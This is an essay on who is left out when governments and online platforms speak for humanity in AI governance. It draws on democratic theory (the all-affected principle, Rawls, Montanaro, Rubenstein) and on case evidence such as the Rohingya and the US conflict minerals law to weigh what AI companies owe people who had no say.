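# Representing people whose governments and platforms do not represent them

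## Who is left out when governments and online platforms speak for humanity?

Political representation means speaking or deciding for people who are absent. Advanced artificial intelligence has produced an unusually large case of it, because a handful of companies decide how their AI systems answer contested questions and which requests they refuse, and people in nearly every country live with the results. Officials who regulate these companies also decide for others when they rank risks or set limits. Both groups have reason to ask what people everywhere want, partly for legitimacy and partly because a rule that suits a few rich countries may work badly elsewhere. The European Union has already drawn on public opinion research to set the risk categories of its AI Act, as Hadfield and Konya note in *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026). A diplomat or pollster who reports what people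 want acts as an interpreter of humanity's interests, which is any person, body or procedure that tells the makers or overseers of an AI system what people as a whole want or need.

Interpreters usually look for humanity's views through one of two channels. The state channel is representation by governments in treaties, at the United Nations and at the international AI summits that began in 2023. The online channel consists of internet survey panels, web consultations, platform data and the text that developers use to train models.

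Governments, online platforms, or both leave out four groups: citizens of authoritarian states, stateless people, people who are offline or cannot read, and speakers of languages with little digital text. The groups differ greatly in size, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Authorization, accountability and interests

Authorization is an act by which people give someone the right to speak or decide for them, such as voting in an election or signing a power of attorney. It happens before the representative acts, and it has limits. A voter who picked a party for its tax policy has only weakly authorized the resulting government to negotiate about AI.

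Accountability is the power of the people represented to demand reasons from a representative already in the role, and to sanction or remove them. A representative can have authorization without accountability, or the reverse. A president who wins a fair election and then abolishes the next one was authorized but is no longer accountable. A hereditary chief whom nobody chose may still have to answer to an assembly that can depose him.

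Neither idea settles whether a representative should convey people's interests or their stated wishes. A person's interests are what would make her life go better, and her stated wishes are what she tells someone who asks. These differ when she lacks information, fears the listener or has learned to expect little. Someone can say with fair confidence that a remote village needs clean water without consulting the villagers, but would have to ask them whether they want an AI system to give their children medical advice. The all-affected principle concerns whether they also have a right to be asked simply because the decision affects them.

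### Where the state channel loses people

A government can represent a person's views in a negotiation only if the person is a national of some state, that state's nationals can choose and dismiss their government, and the government is included in the negotiation. Most governments were not included in the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed it, but their citizens had no free election in which to reward or punish their ministers for what they had agreed to.

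*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6 billion people, or 74% of the world's population, lived under autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. The report uses data from V-Dem, the standard source for figures on elections, a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts.

It seems safest to read that total as two separate groups. In closed autocracies, home to 2.3 billion people, the executive faces no multiparty election. Electoral autocracies, home to 3.8 billion, hold such elections, but the fairness of the vote and the freedom to speak and organize fall short of what Nord and colleagues count as sufficient. Voters there still have some influence over the government, and opposition parties sometimes win. The total also depends heavily on how a few very large countries are classified. India,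 with roughly 1.45 billion people, accounts for about a quarter of the 6 billion, so counting it as a democracy would lower the share of the world's population living in autocracies to about 56%. Indonesia and Mexico sit in a "grey zone" where measurement error could put them on either side of the line between democracy and autocracy. Allowing for that error in all countries, the number of autocracies lies between 84 and 105, with 92 as the best estimate.

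Stateless people are left out even where elections are fair. International law defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national under the operation of its law (Manby, 2025, *Statelessness and digital identity*). The official count was 4.5 million at the end of 2025, about one person in 1,800 worldwide, according to *Global Trends* (2026), the annual statistical report of the UN Refugee Agency (UNHCR). This includes people of undetermined nationality, who lack proof of any nationality and either have links to several states or live in a country whose authorities believe they may belong to another.

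UNHCR expects the true number of stateless people to be much higher than its total, which includes data from only 100 countries. The agency has displacement statistics of some kind for 190, and some of the countries that report nothing on statelessness have known stateless populations. Even a willing government would struggle to count stateless people. Manby explains that an official has to apply the laws of every relevant state to the facts of a person's birth, parentage and residence, and the person has to prove those facts, often without papers. Very few countries have a procedure for determining statelessness. The recorded total therefore depends on administrative effort as well as on how many people are stateless. In 2025 the recorded numbers rose in Bangladesh and Malaysia, which UNHCR attributes mainly to better registration of people who had arrived in earlier years.

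It would be a mistake to picture all of them as refugees. Only about 1.6 million of the 4.5 million are displaced. UNHCR records 931,000 stateless people in Côte d'Ivoire and some 610,000 in Thailand who have not fled from anywhere, and most stateless people in the world, according to Manby, live in the country where they were born. When the government of that country negotiates on behalf of its citizens, it negotiates for a public to which they do not legally belong. (What the law does allow them is a separate matter.)

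### Where the online channel loses people

Online platforms most obviously leave out people who are not online. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Usage is also lower among rural residents than urban ones (63% versus 82%) and among women than men (74% versus 79%).

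Lack of signal explains little of why people are offline. About 97% of people live within range of at least a 3G network. Even if the other 3% are all offline, about seven in eight offline people have coverage they do not use. Cost is one likely reason. In the least developed countries, the median price of a mobile data package is 6.1% of average national income per head, three times the usual affordability target. Across low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone.

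The 6.3 billion also includes many people an online survey would be unlikely to reach. UNICEF's *Proportion of individuals using the Internet* defines a user as anyone who has used the internet from any location in the last three months, so a single session on a cousin's phone counts. Someone with that sort of access is unlikely to join a survey panel or to write much that ends up in a model's training data. The figure is also less reliable for countries without an official household survey, where ITU estimates it.

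Taking part in a written online consultation requires literacy as well as an internet connection. *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), puts the number of adults and young people without basic literacy at 739 million in 2024, two thirds of them women, and adult literacy at 88%. UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) still used the 739 million figure in September 2026. These numbers are based on census and household survey data that the UNESCO Institute for Statistics compiles from over 130 countries. Under the definition reproduced in Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2025), a literate person is someone aged 15 or over who can, with understanding, read and write a short, simple statement about everyday life. A web consultation on AI policy requires much more advanced reading and writing,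 so 739 million is better read as the minimum number of adults whom a written questionnaire excludes.

Exclusion by language is harder to put in one figure, because the usual counts are of languages, while what matters is how many people are left out. *Ethnologue*, the usual catalogue, lists a little over 7,000 living languages. Google's translation service, among the broadest in public use, covered 243 after an expansion in June 2024, or about one in thirty. That ratio exaggerates the share of people left out, since the languages with the most speakers are added first and many of the rest have very few. But the number of people affected is not trivial. Google estimates that the 110 languages it added that month have more than 614 million speakers, around 8% of the world's population. Many of them also speak a larger language and can take part in that one, though perhaps with less ease and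 precision. Even languages that are included in such products may work poorly there, as is true of some low-resource languages (those with too little digital text or speech for AI systems to handle them well).

A survey sample can look global and still be narrow. Global Dialogues, a recurring survey about AI, recruits around 1,000 people online for each wave, across 50 to 70 countries. Hadfield and Konya score its samples from 0 to 1 by how closely their make-up matches the world's population. Over seven waves, the samples scored 0.99 for the balance of men and women and 0.83 for the spread across continents. They averaged 0.42 for country combined with urban or rural residence, where a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could have reached 0.95. The scores compare samples with the population by country, sex, age, religion and urban or rural residence, but not by internet access or literacy.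 An online sample could therefore match the world's population perfectly in every category measured without including anyone who is offline.

### How the groups overlap

The four counts come from separate sources with different dates, so they cannot simply be added up, but they do allow rough bounds. Since 2.2 billion people live in democracies and 6.3 billion use the internet, at least 4 billion internet users must live under autocracies. At most 2.2 billion people, about a quarter of humanity, have both a free vote and an internet connection. The actual number is lower because some citizens of democracies are offline.

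For those 4 billion people, the online channel may be the only one of the two with much chance of carrying their own words. But speech is often risky in their countries, so an interpreter may not be able to count on the online channel to make up for what the state channel lacks. Nord and colleagues found that over the past decade, government censorship of the media worsened in 44 countries and media self-censorship worsened in 39.

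A software engineer in Shanghai reads and writes all day in Mandarin, a language that AI systems handle well, and her posts may well be in a training set. The online channel reaches her, but it picks up only what she judged safe to write. China takes part in some of the main international talks on AI, including the Bletchley summit, and its delegates there speak in her name. She did not authorize them and cannot remove them. They might still advance some of her interests, such as cheap access to the technology, but their participation is not evidence of what she thinks.

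A farmer in rural northern Ghana may be in nearly the opposite position. Ghana is an electoral democracy in the V-Dem data, so she can help to vote a government out. But if she has no phone, never learned to read and speaks a language with little digital text, she will not be on any web panel, and no AI model will have been trained on anything she wrote. Her government represents her, but only coarsely, because her one vote has to cover roads, schools and prices as well as anything her foreign ministry might say about AI. The ministry cannot learn her views on AI from that vote.

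Fair elections can still leave out stateless people, including those who are easy to reach online. A stateless student in Bangkok who reads Thai and owns a smartphone, for example, would have no vote even if Thailand's elections became perfectly fair.

A Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh can face all of these exclusions at once. The Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar, are the world's largest stateless group. UNHCR counts 1.8 million of them, 41% of all recorded stateless people, and 1.2 million are refugees in Bangladesh. A woman in one of the camps there comes from a country that does not recognize her as a citizen and does not give its recognized citizens a free vote. Bangladesh was also a closed autocracy at the end of 2025, under an unelected interim government, but an election there would not have helped her because she is not a national. She may have no internet connection of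 her own and may be unable to read, and there is little digital text in the Rohingya language. Some Rohingya in the camps do write and post online, and they are the ones an interpreter is likely to hear.

In 2025 the government of Bangladesh and UNHCR recorded the biometric data of about 136,500 Rohingya who had arrived in recent years, which gave them access to assistance in the camps. Manby warns that registration does not by itself resolve the position of people whose nationality is in doubt, and may make it worse. Nor does it authorize anyone to speak for them. UNHCR raises the situation of the Rohingya with governments, and probably understands their need for food, safety and legal status better than any ministry does. But the refugees did not choose UNHCR and cannot dismiss it, and it can understand their needs without knowing what they think about AI.

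## What is owed to people who had no say?

Suppose a company in California is deciding how its AI system will answer questions about religion and family in a country where several million people use it. A nineteen-year-old woman asks whether she may refuse the husband her parents have chosen. A man asks what to tell his relatives now that he has stopped praying. The system could repeat the teaching that most people around them accept, set out several positions, or give the advice it would give in San Francisco. People in the country cannot vote on this choice, and the company has not asked them about it.

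What the company owes these users depends on what gives a person a claim over someone else's decision. She might have a claim because the decision affects her, or because it binds or coerces her. She might have one because she belongs to a people whose own institutions should speak for her. Or she might have one because she has basic interests that no one's decision should damage. Philosophers developed these answers mostly for questions about voting and borders, and some fit a company's product better than others.

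### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. It descends from a Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all, and the political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its modern form in 1970. Dahl was writing about governments, but in *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024), most contributors extend it to companies, charities and other organizations, which would include AI companies.

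Robert Goodin, its best-known defender, starts by asking why neighbours should vote together at all. His answer, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), is that people who live close together deal with one another more often, over more matters, more deeply and with more certainty than strangers do. That gives them reason to make common rules and share control over them. Nearness is only a rough sign of these dealings, so where distant people now affect each other in the same ways, the same reason supports giving them votes too. Goodin would leave local matters to local voters and add a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone affected across borders has one vote for representatives.

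The users in the example have a good claim under this view, because many of them consult the system often and it affects some of them deeply. But the higher tier does not exist, and Goodin's proposal does not cover what a company should do in the meantime. Saunders-Hastings and Reich partly address this question in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*. They allow that in a just world, private bodies might be free to act as they liked within rules that everyone had helped to make. But where people had no part in making the rules, the duty to include them can fall on the private bodies that hold the power. Saunders-Hastings and Reich write about charitable foundations, but they say this part of their argument also covers profit-seeking firms.

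### The all-subjected principle

The all-subjected principle is narrower because it gives a say only to people whom a government binds by law or coerces. Arash Abizadeh's version, in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), rests on the value of personal autonomy. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he holds that people can run their own lives only if they have the mental capacity to make plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from the will of others. He argues that coercion always damages independence, even when it leaves a person plenty of options, so whoever coerces owes a justification. Under liberalism, the coercer can work out that justification alone if it takes everyone's interests into account, but democracy requires that the people coerced actually take part in the process. Since border guards use force and threats against foreigners as well as citizens,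 Abizadeh concludes that a democratic state owes foreigners a part in deciding how it controls its borders.

Abizadeh argues that a people cannot decide by vote who belongs to it, because somebody would first have to decide who votes on that, and so on without end. He infers that the demos, the people entitled to rule, has no fixed boundary. Sofia Näsström (2011) draws a more political lesson from the same regress and leaves the boundary permanently open to challenge by those outside it.

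Other philosophers doubt that Abizadeh's argument applies to border control. David Miller replied in 2010 that a state that refuses a foreigner entry prevents her from doing one thing, which falls short of coercing her. The principle also has two versions, one based on legal obligation and one on coercion, and Andrić (2020) concludes that neither correctly identifies who, on reflection, ought to have a say.

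On either version, the users in the example get little. The company makes no law for them and threatens nobody, and a user who dislikes an answer can close the app. She would have a claim against her own government if it required schools or courts to rely on the system. But Raz's condition of independence rules out manipulation as well as coercion. A system that quietly steered users towards or away from a faith would subject them to the company's will, and someone who accepts Abizadeh's starting point should object to that even though his principle mentions only coercion. So it may be better to treat subjection as one serious way of being affected, which is roughly the position Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reach in *Enfranchising all subjected*.

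### Peoples and their institutions

A state-based view holds that a people speaks through its own institutions and that outsiders should deal with those. John Rawls gave the most developed version in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagines representatives of peoples choosing principles for dealing with one another without knowing how large, rich or powerful their own people is. He argues that liberal democracies would agree on terms such as independence, non-intervention and respect for human rights, and that some non-democratic peoples, which he calls "decent", would accept the same terms and deserve equal standing.

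Rawls sets fairly strict conditions for decency. A decent people must have no aggressive aims. Its law must secure a short list of human rights, including life, freedom from slavery, personal property and some liberty of conscience, and must impose duties that members can recognize as moral ones. Its judges and officials must sincerely believe that the law serves a common good. It need not give each person one vote, but it must have what Rawls calls a decent consultation hierarchy, in which members belong to groups, bodies representing those groups get a hearing, anyone may dissent, and officials have to give dissenters a serious reply. His invented example is Kazanistan, a Muslim country that reserves its highest offices for Muslims and lets other faiths worship without fear.

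If the country in the example were Kazanistan, the company should put its question to those representative bodies and give their answer real weight, even where it differs from what Californians think about marriage. Critics of Rawls object that this may leave the nineteen-year-old with a weaker voice than her father or her cleric, because his scheme gives standing to peoples rather than persons. Rawls thought liberal societies still owed decent peoples respect, and that withholding it would make reform from within less likely.

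Few authoritarian governments could claim this respect. Rawls uses the term "benevolent absolutism" for regimes that honour most human rights but give their members no meaningful part in political decisions, and he does not count them as well ordered. Stilz sets a similar test in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*. A people can govern itself without elections, even under a king, if its institutions reflect shared commitments that its members formed under free speech and free association, and if the members have some way to withdraw their consent. A government that jails its critics cannot show that it meets that test, so the company could not assume that its ministry of religious affairs speaks for the people. Stateless people gain nothing from this view, because they lack what Hannah Arendt called the "right to have rights".

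### Protection with or without a voice

On a rights-based view, the content of a decision matters more than who took part in it. Fung and Gray report that Joseph Carens takes this view of immigration, putting questions about what states may do to migrants ahead of questions about participation. In the example, the company should, on this view, work out which basic interests are at stake and protect them. The woman needs accurate information about forced marriage and somewhere safe to turn. The man needs privacy because leaving Islam can carry a death sentence in some countries. They would need these protections even if a perfect survey found that most of their compatriots would deny them.

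This view protects minorities more reliably than any other. But basic rights do not cover most of what people ask about religion and family, such as whether a widowed grandmother should live with her son or how warmly to speak of a cousin who has converted. The company will still have to answer these questions, and if it consults nobody, its answers will probably reflect its staff's own views.

### Objections to giving everyone a say

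The all-affected principle may have no limit, because almost everyone is affected by almost everything. The answers a system gives in one country also affect parents, clerics and future in-laws who never use it. Dahl saw this difficulty at once. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there ought to have a vote in US elections. Goodin once accepted that the principle has no limit and argued for giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

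Mark Warren, whose chapter follows Goodin's, tries to restore a limit in two ways. He counts only effects on a person's self-development and self-determination, which are her chances to develop her abilities and to govern her own life together with others. He also gives people a stronger claim to influence the more they have at stake, so the woman facing an arranged marriage would have a strong claim and a passing tourist almost none. People can have influence without a vote, through protest, public argument, legal standing and advocacy groups. This makes the principle workable, but someone has to judge which interests are essential.

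Stilz thinks the problem goes deeper, and she borrows an example from Robert Nozick in which four men propose to a woman. Her choice affects all of them profoundly, and one may well have a self-development interest in marrying the person he loves, yet none of them should get a vote. Stilz extends the point to organizations, arguing that Harvard did not owe a say in its admissions policy to the 35,315 applicants it rejected in 2016. An AI company could likewise argue that what its product says is its own business.

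The comparison with Harvard is weaker than it looks, because AI companies claim to be acting for people's benefit. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that those who act for other people's benefit must meet a stricter standard in how they affect them. It may be acceptable for a firm pursuing its own profit to impose some side effects on others, but an organization that says it is promoting people's interests, while giving them no say in what those interests are, also insults them. A company that says it fixed its answers on marriage for the good of its users must meet that stricter standard.

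Being affected by a decision might still entitle people only to have their interests considered. Stilz distinguishes a duty to consider someone's interests, which nearly every moral theory accepts, from a duty to give that person influence over the outcome. The two can conflict. Suppose factories in Peru pollute Bolivia, and both countries vote on a joint limit. Thirty million Peruvians who want to keep the jobs can outvote ten million Bolivians who want clean air, and an international commission that heard both sides might treat the Bolivians more fairly. A vote on the AI system could create the same conflict if a majority decided that it should tell wives to obey their husbands. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the All-Affected Principle Is Groundless*, also ask why being affected should create a right to take part at all, and *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*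 argues that the supposed wrong in being affected is underspecified.

Stilz herself supplies part of the reply, noting that a benevolent monarch could consider all his subjects' interests and still leave them without power. Saunders-Hastings and Reich think the principle really rests on this point, because people are competent and entitled to say what their interests are, and consideration from above denies that. In *Voice and Vote*, Gillerke (2022) offers a position between the two, treating the all-affected and all-subjected principles as complementary and matching them to different kinds of inclusion. Roughly, people affected by a decision should get a voice, and people under a government's rule should get a vote. For the company's decision, a voice looks easier to defend than a vote, since it gives users a hearing without putting the nineteen-year-old's safety in the hands of a majority.

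The objection from self-determination applies to outsiders who bypass a government. A company that polls a country's citizens and acts on the results becomes a rival to their institutions. Stilz worries more generally that the all-affected principle gives influence to people who do not share a group's commitments. If the Navajo Nation chooses the language of its elementary schools, English teachers looking for work have an interest in the result but no right to a say.

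Abizadeh would answer that the appeal to self-determination assumes what it needs to prove, namely who the "self" is. Terry Macdonald, whose work on global supply chains Fung and Gray summarize, offers a more practical answer. Governments are often more beholden to the companies operating on their territory than to their own citizens, and then the affected communities may deal with the companies directly. In the AI example, the outsider has also already intervened. The system will produce answers about arranged marriage whether or not anyone consults the users, so leaving them out does not make their country more independent. The objection is strongest where a government has real authorization. In Ghana, an elected parliament that has debated family law can claim a standing that no web panel has, and the company would need a good reason to bypass it, such as a threat to someone's basic rights.

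### Adaptive preferences

All this assumes that people's answers are a fair guide to their interests. Some answers are insincere because honesty is dangerous (preference falsification, which is a separate problem). Adaptive preferences are sincere, but people have formed them by adjusting what they want to what deprivation or oppression allows. The economist Amartya Sen made this idea central to his criticism of measuring welfare by satisfaction. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with about one in forty of the widows, though the widows were generally worse off. Sen's explanation is that the widows complained less because they had learned to expect little.

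Martha Nussbaum found the same pattern in interviews in India. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for years and accepted that men would earn more and win promotions closed to her. Nussbaum concludes that justice cannot be judged by what people say they want. She proposes a list of ten central capabilities, things every person should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and having some control over her surroundings. She argues that governments should secure these whether or not people ask for them, though each person may decline to use them.

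An interpreter of humanity's interests could easily take this as permission to stop listening. If the nineteen-year-old says she is content for her parents to choose, the interpreter can attribute this to adaptation and overrule her. Serene Khader argues against overruling people on that basis in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011).

 

Khader accepts that some preferences are bad for the people who hold them and would probably change under better conditions, but she denies that having them shows a general inability to judge. People adapt in some parts of life and not in others, and a choice that looks like submission is often a bargain. A woman may defer to her parents over marriage because their support is the only insurance she has, and she may know exactly what she is giving up. An outsider cannot tell whether she is bargaining or has lowered her hopes without asking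 her what she gains from the arrangement and what she would want if she had other ways to live. Khader therefore wants aid workers who suspect an adaptive preference to start a discussion with the person concerned.

Interpreters are also likely to suspect adaptation mainly in views they disagree with. A Californian who hears a young woman defend arranged marriage will wonder what shaped her view, but probably won't wonder that when she rejects it. It would be fairer to ask in both cases.

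Even well-founded confidence about people's needs can mislead. Saunders-Hastings and Reich describe an AIDS programme that the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000. By 2005 deaths from AIDS had fallen significantly, but deaths in pregnancy and among children had risen, and critics suspected that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors out of primary care. Saunders-Hastings and Reich think the foundation's work probably does far more good than harm. Their objection to it would hold even if it did no harm, because people who benefit from a decision can still object that someone else defined their interests for them. An interpreter that believes it knows better may be right about clean water or physical safety, and should act to protect them, but its belief about how a family ought to live is a guess, and it owes people the chance to correct it.

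### Six possible duties

The duties below are ordered by how much control they give the people affected, from least to most. They are not in order of importance, since a company that shared power with its users and then exposed them to violence would have failed at the most basic duty.

| Duty | What it would mean in the example | Which views support it |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | Keep questions about faith and marriage private, and avoid advice that puts a user in danger | All four |
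| Consider | Before choosing a rule, work out what it would do to different users, including women and religious minorities | All four |
| Inform | Publish the rule in local languages and explain how to object | The all-affected view, because nobody can influence a rule she has not heard of; the rights-based view where ignorance puts people at risk; the state-based view at least towards the people's institutions |
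| Consult | Ask users and the people around them before fixing the rule | The all-affected view; the state-based view, through the people's own bodies; the rights-based view only as a way to find out what people need |
| Give reasons | Answer the main objections publicly, above all when overruling a majority | The all-affected view; the all-subjected view where there is coercion; Rawls's account of decent peoples, which demands it of their officials |
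| Share power | Give representatives of the users seats, votes or a veto | The all-affected view in Goodin's form; the all-subjected view if a state imposes the system; the state-based view for legitimate institutions; the rights-based view only if nothing else protects people |

The company in the example could carry out the first five without waiting for a world parliament or for its users' government to reform. The case for sharing power is more contested, and it gets stronger the harder the system is to avoid. A user can leave if she has several good alternatives, but not if one system answers most of her country's questions about marriage or the state builds it into schools and courts. The company's decision then begins to resemble a law. Even then, the company should not share so much power that a majority could remove the protections the nineteen-year-old needs.

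## Can someone speak for people who did not choose them?

A company that wants to consult or share power with people it cannot easily reach needs someone who can speak for them. The candidates are usually aid organisations, campaigners, academics, celebrities and exiles. Some know the people they speak for very well and others hardly at all, but those people did not choose any of them. They are self-appointed representatives, and political theorists disagree about how much that counts against them.

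### Representation without a vote

In a 1792 letter about the rights of Irish Catholics, the politician Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of virtual representation, in which people are represented by someone they did not elect but who shares their interests and sympathises with their feelings. On this view, a manufacturing town with no seat in Parliament lost little if the members for similar towns defended the same trade. British ministers had used much the same argument in the 1760s to tell American colonists that Parliament already represented them, but the colonists did not accept it. Burke himself denied that Ireland's Protestant rulers virtually represented its Catholics, and he doubted that virtual representation could last unless some members of the represented group could vote.

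Jane Mansbridge revived the idea in *Rethinking Representation* (2003) under the name surrogate representation. She was writing about legislators who speak for people outside their districts. Barney Frank, a congressman from Massachusetts, for example, spoke for gay people across the United States. A gay man in Texas could send Frank money but could not vote him out. The term now also covers people outside legislatures who represent people who cannot choose or remove them.

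Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2010), starts from what people do when they claim to represent someone. In his scheme, a maker presents an audience with a subject that stands for an object, which relates to a referent (Nuske 2020, *Who gets to judge?*). Suppose an aid organisation tells UN delegates that its director speaks for Rohingya refugees who long to go home. The organisation is the maker, the director is the subject and the delegates are the audience. The referent is the actual people in the camps, with all their disagreements. The object is the organisation's picture of them as people who want above all to return. Saward stresses that any such picture includes some wishes and leaves out others.

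The delegates' acceptance gives the director influence, but Saward says the people she claims to represent should judge whether she deserves it. He would treat her as provisionally authorised if a reasonable number of them continued not to object, in a society open enough for them to do so. That condition is not met for most of the people at issue here. An engineer in Shanghai cannot safely contradict people who speak for her, and a farmer with no phone will probably never hear what such people say. Nuske adds that a person can feel represented without being represented, which is one reason to look for a stricter test.

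### The conflict minerals law

A 2010 US law is a concrete case for applying the stricter tests. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo were taking money from mines that produced tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. To cut off this income, Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banking, required companies listed on the US stock market to trace these minerals in their products and report whether they came from the conflict zone.

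Two advocacy organisations, Enough in the United States and Global Witness in Britain, led the campaign for the law. According to Rubenstein, in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), they wrote the section with the activist John Prendergast. Her source is the political scientist Laura Seay, a severe critic of the law. Seay also wrote that members of Congress let Enough choose most of the witnesses at their hearings. Enough has denied involvement in a later public meeting that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) held about the rules, though it acknowledged that several of its staff attended.

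Seay wrote that Congolese civil society leaders and scholars had predicted much of what went wrong, but Congress mostly did not hear them. One of those leaders, Eric Kajemba, said organisations in the east, such as the Pole Institute, were already working on the problem. He said he was not very happy with Enough or Global Witness, but they were very influential and his side was ready to work with them. The miners had even less access. Congolese organisations later estimated that the law had seriously harmed 5 to 12 million people, counting miners and their dependents.

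The law did not forbid anyone to buy Congolese minerals, but tracing them was costly, and many companies found it easier to buy elsewhere (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018, *More legislation, more violence?*). A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin stopped buying it. Meanwhile, President Kabila had unexpectedly banned all small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011.

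Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, published the first quantitative study of the law's effect on violence, using data up to 2012. They found that looting of civilians increased and fighting shifted towards gold mines. They argue that an armed group living off a tin mine has reason to leave local people enough to keep working. When tin became unprofitable, such groups robbed civilians instead, or fought over gold, which is easy to smuggle.

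Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mining sites instead of 659 and three more years of data. They estimate that in territories with an average number of gold mines, the law raised the incidence of battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%, compared with the averages before it passed. The boycott also seems to have killed children. In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) studied births before 2013 near the mines that the policy targeted and estimate that the policy raised the probability of infant death there by at least 143%. They also found suggestive evidence that mothers had cut back on health care for their babies.

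The longer-term evidence is slightly more favourable to the law, but it is disputed. Using data up to 2019, Baik and colleagues (2024) found that violence had fallen around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but risen around gold mines. In *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026) dispute the fall because Baik and colleagues dated the law's effect from 2014, when companies had to start reporting. Buyers had changed their behaviour as soon as the law passed, so the comparison period already included some of its effects. With data from 2004 to 2022, Rockmore and colleagues found no reduction in violence, a spread of conflict across territories with gold mines, and no measurable effect around the other mines.

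These estimates may understate or overstate the harm the law caused. Researchers had to compare more exposed territories with less exposed ones nearby, and if fighters moved from one to the other, the comparison understates the damage. The studies also count Kabila's ban as part of the response to the law, but some scholars think his government had its own reasons for wanting small miners off industrial concessions. If so, the American campaigners are responsible for less of the harm. Still, only a very large correction would make this evidence show that the law succeeded.

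The advocates mainly answer that hardship in the mining towns had to be accepted to shrink the black market, and that armed groups with less mineral income are weaker. Enough defended the law in 2011, but Rubenstein reads its report a year later as only somewhat positive. In 2014, 70 academics and experts wrote in an open letter that the campaign had misunderstood how minerals and conflict were related. The advocates kept their position, and when a draft order to suspend the law leaked from the Trump administration in 2017, human rights activists called it a gift to armed groups. Not all Congolese agreed with the critics either, and Congo's minister of mines also warned that suspension would encourage armed groups.

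### Montanaro: who can hold the speaker to account?

In *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2017), Montanaro argues that the lack of an election does not settle whether someone can represent others. She points out that a vote is an imprecise tool even for people who have one, and that no electorate matches the group of people affected by trade rules or pollution. Her earlier doctoral thesis, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, based the case for such representatives on the all-affected principle, because they can organise people who are affected by a decision but whom no electoral district contains.

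Her test separates the people someone claims to speak for from the people who can authorise and sanction that person. The musician Bono claims to speak for Africans living with poverty and disease, but he looks for authorisation to the members of ONE, the campaign he co-founded, which counted more than 7 million members in 2016. If most of those members are not Africans living with poverty and disease, Bono may do those Africans a great deal of good, but he does not represent them democratically. An association that admits only bakers, by contrast, can be authorised and sanctioned by the bakers it speaks for. Its members can withhold their fees, vote out the leadership or complain in public, and anyone affected by what it says about bakers' interests is entitled to join.

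Montanaro describes three ways this can go wrong. In a skewed outcome, the representative gives more voice to people who already have plenty, sometimes the better-off members of a disadvantaged group. Dara Strolovitch found this pattern in a survey of 286 organisations, in which American women's groups paid more attention to affirmative action in higher education than to welfare reform. A surrogate outcome gives the affected people a presence in the debate but leaves control with someone else, typically donors. A failed outcome gives them neither a real presence nor control.

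By this measure, the conflict minerals campaign was surrogate representation at best. A miner in South Kivu had no membership to cancel or donation to withhold. He could object publicly, and others did so on his behalf, but they had no way to penalize the campaigners for ignoring them. For miners who lost their living, it looks more like a failed outcome, since people in the Washington debate described the victims of armed groups as needing rescue and seldom as having jobs to protect.

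For many of the people this subject concerns, no representative could pass this test. A prisoner in an authoritarian state, for example, cannot authorise anyone. Montanaro allows for such cases, but would judge the surrogate by the results and more warily than usual.

### Rubenstein: is the speaker misusing power?

Enough and Global Witness could reply that they never claimed to represent Congolese miners and were only giving expert advice on an American law. Advocacy organisations often say this. When Rubenstein searched the websites of 15 of the largest humanitarian and development organisations in 2012, she found none claiming to represent poor people. She thinks it is a mistake to argue with them about this, because much of what they do is not representation. When they do represent people, others could often do it better, so trying to be better representatives may be the wrong response.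 An organisation can serve democracy more by stepping back for a local group than by improving how it speaks for people.

She proposes to judge them as holders of quasi-governmental power, by which she means influence over the laws and practices of coercive institutions. She examines the minerals campaign and a 2011 report on Ghana's health insurance, which Oxfam commissioned jointly with three Ghanaian organisations. The report put effective coverage at perhaps 18% of Ghanaians, while the insurance authority's figures implied 62%. The authority called the report an attack on an African achievement, but then changed its method and published a much lower figure.

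Rubenstein considers damaging the basic interests of poor or marginalised people the gravest misuse of power. Her matching principle forbids advocates from doing significant damage of this kind to anyone, and requires the expected benefits for poor people as a whole to exceed the expected harm. In 2014 she thought the minerals campaign had probably violated this principle, but that new evidence might still clear the campaigners. Most of the evidence since then has gone against them. Good intentions and research do not seem to have been enough. Global Witness did not publish its survey of seven mining communities until August 2012, two years after the law passed.

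Advocates can also displace the people affected, or others with a better claim to speak for them. They should keep this to a minimum, whatever the results. Even if the law had brought peace, the people who wrote it would have displaced Congolese organisations that needed the chance to correct the plan and gain experience of Washington. Oxfam accidentally displaced its Ghanaian partners a little, because the World Bank kept calling their joint publication "the Oxfam report" and largely ignored the partners.

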